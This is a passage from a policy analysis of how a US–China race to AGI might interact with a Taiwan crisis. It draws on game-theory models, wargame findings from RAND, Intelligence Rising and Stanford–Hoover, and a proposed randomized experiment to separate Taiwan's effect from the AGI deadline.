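The United States gets more from sabotage whether China refrains (5 instead of 3) or also sabotages (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each.

In game theory, players can avoid mutual sabotage if they expect to meet again. Let w be the chance of another round, and suppose each country cooperates until the other sabotages it, then retaliates forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 per round, or 3/(1 − w) in total. Sabotage today is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more.

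Suppose a round lasts a year and the arrival of AGI ends the game. If both governments think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, w is 0.8 and cooperation survives. If they come to think the chance is 60%, w falls to 0.4 and both have a reason to strike, even though nothing else has changed.

The pressure on a runner-up to act before its rival reaches AGI would exist without Taiwan, and it doesn't always make Taiwan the best target. Blockading the island would hardly slow an American AGI due within six months, whereas destroying a data centre would have an immediate effect, so China's most useful targets would then be the machines already running the American project. The risk of conflict over Taiwan should therefore be highest when AGI looks a few years away, and the danger should shift to laboratories and data centres as it gets closer.

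### Why a Taiwan crisis might be easier to contain

Both governments know roughly what would lead the other to fight over Taiwan. A Chinese law passed in 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, or if Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible. The second condition is vague, but a formal declaration of independence would clearly meet the first. AI has no comparable thresholds. No agreement specifies whether stealing a model's weights is an act of war, or how close a laboratory can get to AGI before its rival feels entitled to stop it.

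China and the United States also have practice at signalling over Taiwan. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near the island, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and neither side escalated further. Chinese exercises around Taiwan are threatening, but officials in Washington have seen many and can compare each new one with the last. The military deployments around Taiwan in *AI 2027* are signals of this kind.

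Habits of restraint and communication around Taiwan can weaken. Chinese aircraft used to keep mostly to their side of an unofficial line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait and now cross it routinely. Beijing suspended several military communication channels with Washington in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, and restored them only after the two presidents met in late 2023.

An invasion of Taiwan, unlike a quarantine, would need weeks or months of visible preparation, which would give other governments time to warn Beijing or bargain with it. Sabotaging a training run needs no such build-up, and the victim might not recognise the sabotage for weeks.

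The expected losses are the strongest reason for restraint. Suppose that if both sides attack each other, the dispute becomes a war over Taiwan, and each gets −10 instead of 1. Sabotage is then no longer always the better choice, because if the United States is sure that China will attack, it does better to hold back and get 0 than to attack and get −10.

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. With these payoffs, the symmetrical solution has each country attacking one time in six, so both attack about 3% of the time. In the original game they sabotaged each other every time, but this did little harm. A link to Taiwan could therefore make hostile moves rarer but the worst outcome far worse. It also gives each government a reason to look as if it will never back down, which can lead both to attack.

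Chips also give negotiators something to trade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post on whether war or AGI might come first, considers a settlement in which the United States loosens its export controls or lets China use technology from TSMC or ASML. Washington might not think it was giving up much if it didn't take AGI seriously at that point. Such a deal would leave the question of sovereignty unresolved, but it could let Beijing claim a success and stop.

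### The endgame of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, Taiwan crises ranged from a blockade that both sides contained to Chinese invasions that captured TSMC's fabs. The other conflicts the facilitators describe came at the end of the game and usually began with AI itself.

In "quite a few" games, a runner-up attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI in the game. In the facilitators' example, which doesn't involve Taiwan, China and the Chinese company Tencent discover that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to building such a system and launch a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the work. Runners-up sometimes used physical force instead, particularly when two American companies were racing each other, ignoring safety, and frightening the China team.

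Teams that negotiated in the last turns usually started too late to find terms that satisfied both governments. Some signed hurried agreements, but players often broke them, and cyber or military conflict followed in the closing minutes.

The facilitators also noticed that building up military strength could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. Players had to expand their armed forces in public, where opponents could see it, but they could build cyber capabilities in secret. A rival might not discover that it had fallen behind until somebody stole its most valuable model on the final turn. Many players also seemed to think that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military attacks, which may have made them more willing to launch a cyberattack.

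This supports the idea that visible moves are easier to manage, and a Taiwan crisis involves many of them. But the finding concerns preparation for war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centres, reduced the pool of AI talent, lost safety research and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush to deploy their systems. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

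The facilitators mention nuclear use when discussing the endgame but don't say what caused it, so these games don't show whether Taiwan or AI was responsible. They do say that poor security is among the most likely causes of an all-out conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race, because a theft can suddenly change who is winning.

The contained blockade might suggest that Taiwan crises are milder than crises over AI alone, but the invasions of the island suggest the opposite. Timing also makes the two kinds of crisis hard to compare. Before the endgame, while the race was still open, players who used military force usually did so over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. They attacked AI projects directly when somebody was about to win. A crisis on the last turn might be more violent wherever it started, and the facilitators' recollections don't separate the effect of location from that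 of the deadline.

### Crises over AI alone

RAND has run a series of exercises about AI crises that don't have to involve Taiwan. In late 2025 Rich Girven counted 52 runs covering nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 hours of play. Each run takes about two hours, so a typical run must have had around 13 people. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

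The players act as the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They discuss the crisis, consider options their staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.

Predd and colleagues summarise six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence reports show that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

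The players struggled to tell whether either story was true, or what it would mean if it was. Their answers depended mostly on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who thought so were more willing to consider helping American AI in ways that might weaken stability between the United States and China, and they wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Players who worried more about the safety of AI favoured an understanding with Beijing, even if the United States gave up some of its lead.

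None of RAND's six takeaways mentions Taiwan. This suggests that a group of policy people can discuss an AGI emergency without Taiwan dominating the conversation, at least when the scenario starts somewhere else. It is weak evidence about escalation, though, because the exercise ends with a recommendation and no China team responds to it. RAND's four runs of its robot insurgency scenario have the same limitation. They could show how much force American officials are willing to recommend, but a comparison with Taiwan would need at least one more move from the other side.

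Some people are already considering the use of substantial force. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the US and Chinese governments would do. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. He also doubts that AGI is yet the central goal of Chinese AI. But he wants the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI.

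The options in the report include bombing, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its observation that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The report also suggests that a country that has fallen behind could sabotage its rival's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

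Taiwan is a tempting target mainly when China is behind. In this scenario the United States is behind, and an American government that wanted to slow China down would gain very little from attacking the island, because export controls already keep most of TSMC's best chips away from China. Its obvious targets would be on the Chinese mainland.

Even then, Taiwan might not be the most violent choice. A China team that wants to slow American AI and has ruled out doing nothing can stop fuel from reaching Taiwan, which starts at step 3 and leaves someone else to fire first. It can also fire missiles at data centres in Texas or Virginia, which starts at step 4 and kills Americans on American soil. If Taiwan were unavailable as a target, some China teams would give up and others would choose the data centres. The link to Taiwan makes a crisis worse only if enough teams would give up to outweigh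 those that would attack the data centres, and nobody has published figures on how many would do either.

Iran has already attacked data centres in a smaller war, when it bombed Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. Those sites were outside American territory and Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of how the United States or China would react to a strike on its own soil.

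*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that governments should rarely see a reason to start a war over AGI. AGI could make better and faster military decisions than people, but it would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory so hard in a war between great powers. If leaders accept this, they have less reason to rush, and preventive wars should be unlikely.

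The argument seems sound for anyone who believes it. RAND's players' willingness to take risks depended on their own view of the first-mover advantage, and a president who expected AGI to be decisive would not be reassured by an analyst who disagreed. Disagreement about AGI's military value could even make a crisis worse if one government thought the stakes were modest and didn't notice that the other was desperate.

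### Taiwan games with military AI but no race to AGI

Other games include AI in a Taiwan crisis but no race to build AGI. They show roughly how people behave when only the location is the same as in the AGI exercises.

The largest is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. The researchers recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government experience and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

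In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers randomly varied how accurate they said the weapon was and how much training they said its crew had. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that was trying either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

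China's behaviour affected what the human teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. These players seem to have reacted more to their opponent than to the quality of the technology, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that clear signals can control a Taiwan crisis.

However, the experiment could have missed fairly large effects. If half of the 48 teams heard that the weapon was accurate, and about half of all teams would choose a given action anyway, the two groups would need to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. Also, because the first move had no influence on the second, the organisers could measure how aggressive each choice was but not whether one aggressive choice led to another.

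They ran the same game with teams of players simulated by three OpenAI language models. The simulated teams' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the human teams' on 16 of 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But the GPT-4 and GPT-4o teams were more likely than human teams to let the AI weapon pick targets. Turning the simulated players into pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and their discussions were oddly harmonious. These models were no substitute for people in a study of escalation, though all three are now long out of date and newer ones might do better.

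In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) ran a similar, smaller comparison at George Mason University. In their scenario, also set in 2026, the American destroyer USS Barry breaks down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces stop other American ships from reaching it. A committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 managed the crisis at the same time.

The game's opening illustrates well how an accident, in this case an engine failure, can start a Taiwan crisis. But two committees are far too few to test how to respond, because a firm American answer can look wise or reckless depending on whether the person deciding China's moves chooses to back down or shoot.

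In a more recent tabletop exercise, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of the US House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party took part on 21 July 2026. The scenario combined a Taiwan crisis with AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

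A Taiwan crisis could be hard to interpret if it included hidden attacks on American ports or power stations. Ships around the island would be visible, but the US government would have to guess who was responsible for the attacks and how much worse they might get. The calming effect that the Intelligence Rising facilitators saw in open military build-ups would then apply only to the visible part of the crisis.

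### If a war over Taiwan comes first

A war might also start for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI. Beijing could react to an election in Taipei, or a collision at sea could escalate. Xi might decide that his army was ready and that he could not trust his successors to take Taiwan. If a war starts for one of these reasons while AI companies are building larger data centres, people will be tempted to blame the AI race for a war that would have happened anyway.

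The six forecasters put the chance of deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14% over five years, or about 3% a year. Assuming a constant rate, a rough estimate of the chance of a conflict before AGI is 9% if AGI is three years away, 14% if it is five years away and 26% if it is ten. The chance reaches 50% only if AGI is about 23 years away. The forum post's title says that war timelines "might" be shorter than AI timelines, and these estimates don't support a stronger claim. They also include any AI-related wars the forecasters had in mind, so the chance of an unrelated war should be slightly lower.

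A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI might still come to involve it. In the post's scenario, leaders recognise the importance of AGI during the fighting. A government that had ignored its AI companies would start to see them as military assets. It could move their work into secret state projects and attack the other side's fabs and data centres. The conflict would then have spread from Taiwan to AI, the reverse of the order in most AI exercises.

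An AI crisis could be more dangerous if it comes after a war over Taiwan has begun. A government that discovers AGI in peacetime has to decide whether to start a war over it, and most of the reasons for restraint still apply. Once a war has begun, many of the consequences it would have wanted to avoid have already happened. Troops are in position, sanctions are in force, and a data centre looks like one more target to bomb. But the war could also slow the AI race by cutting off new chips, which would make AI somewhat less urgent at a time when other matters had become more so.

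Players will never explore this path in an exercise that opens with an AI breakthrough. A facilitator could include it by starting with an ordinary war over Taiwan and letting the players learn about AGI in the third or fourth turn.

### An experiment to isolate Taiwan's effect

None of these games compares the same AI crisis with and without Taiwan. Intelligence Rising allows for both kinds of crisis, but its players chose where and when to fight. RAND's summary covers a crisis with no opposing team. Hoover's experiment assigned its conditions at random, but every team's scenario was set near Taiwan and none involved a race to AGI. The exercises also have different players, turn lengths and rules. If a Taiwan game ends in war and an AI game doesn't, any of these differences could be the cause.

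A two-by-two experiment would deal with most of this. Organisers would randomly assign each group of players to one of four versions of a crisis that differ only in how close AGI is and where the crisis starts.

| | Trigger in Taiwan | Trigger elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AGI expected in 18 months | China's coast guard stops chip exports from Taiwan | China's coast guard stops memory exports from South Korea |
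| AGI not expected for 20 years | Same action in Taiwan | Same action in South Korea |

South Korea is a useful comparison because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Losing that memory would hurt American AI companies about as much as losing Taiwan's output, and the opening move is at step 3 in all four versions. China has no claim to South Korea, but the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the country, which might make American players fight harder there than over Taiwan. Organisers could repeat the experiment with a country that has no such treaty and tell the players that the loss of compute is the same.

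These invented results show how to read the table. Suppose that when AGI is near, the average game reaches step 4.6 with the trigger in Taiwan and 4.2 with it in South Korea. When AGI is far away, suppose the averages are 4.0 and 3.2. A trigger in Taiwan rather than South Korea then adds 0.4 of a step when AGI is near and 0.8 when it is far away. Having AGI near rather than far away adds 0.6 in Taiwan and 1.0 in South Korea. In this example, setting an AI crisis in Taiwan makes it more violent, but the effect is smaller than in an ordinary crisis.

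That pattern is also a reasonable guess about the real answer. Involving Taiwan probably draws in more countries regardless of what happens with AI. It is likely to have less effect on the level of force when AGI is near, because a desperate government has reasons to escalate anywhere and, by then, better targets than a chip factory. The speed of escalation should depend mostly on the AI deadline. The evidence for these guesses is thin, and a real experiment could easily overturn them.

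If results within each version vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 steps, organisers would need about 36 games of each of the two versions with AGI near, or 72 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-step difference between them at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a one-step change in Taiwan's effect as AGI approaches, they would need about 71 games of each of the four versions, or 284 in total. RAND took about a year to run its first 52 games, so the smaller study looks practical, but the larger one would take an organisation of RAND's size several years.

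The games would also need teams for both governments, and preferably for Taiwan and Japan, so that someone could respond to each move. Every facilitator should run all four versions equally often, using written rules for blockades and strikes. Otherwise, one facilitator's pessimism about Taiwan could be mistaken for an effect of tying the crisis to Taiwan. People who had not run the games could score the transcripts on a fixed scale. Players should not know which turn is the last, because they might be tempted to attack on that turn without facing consequences.
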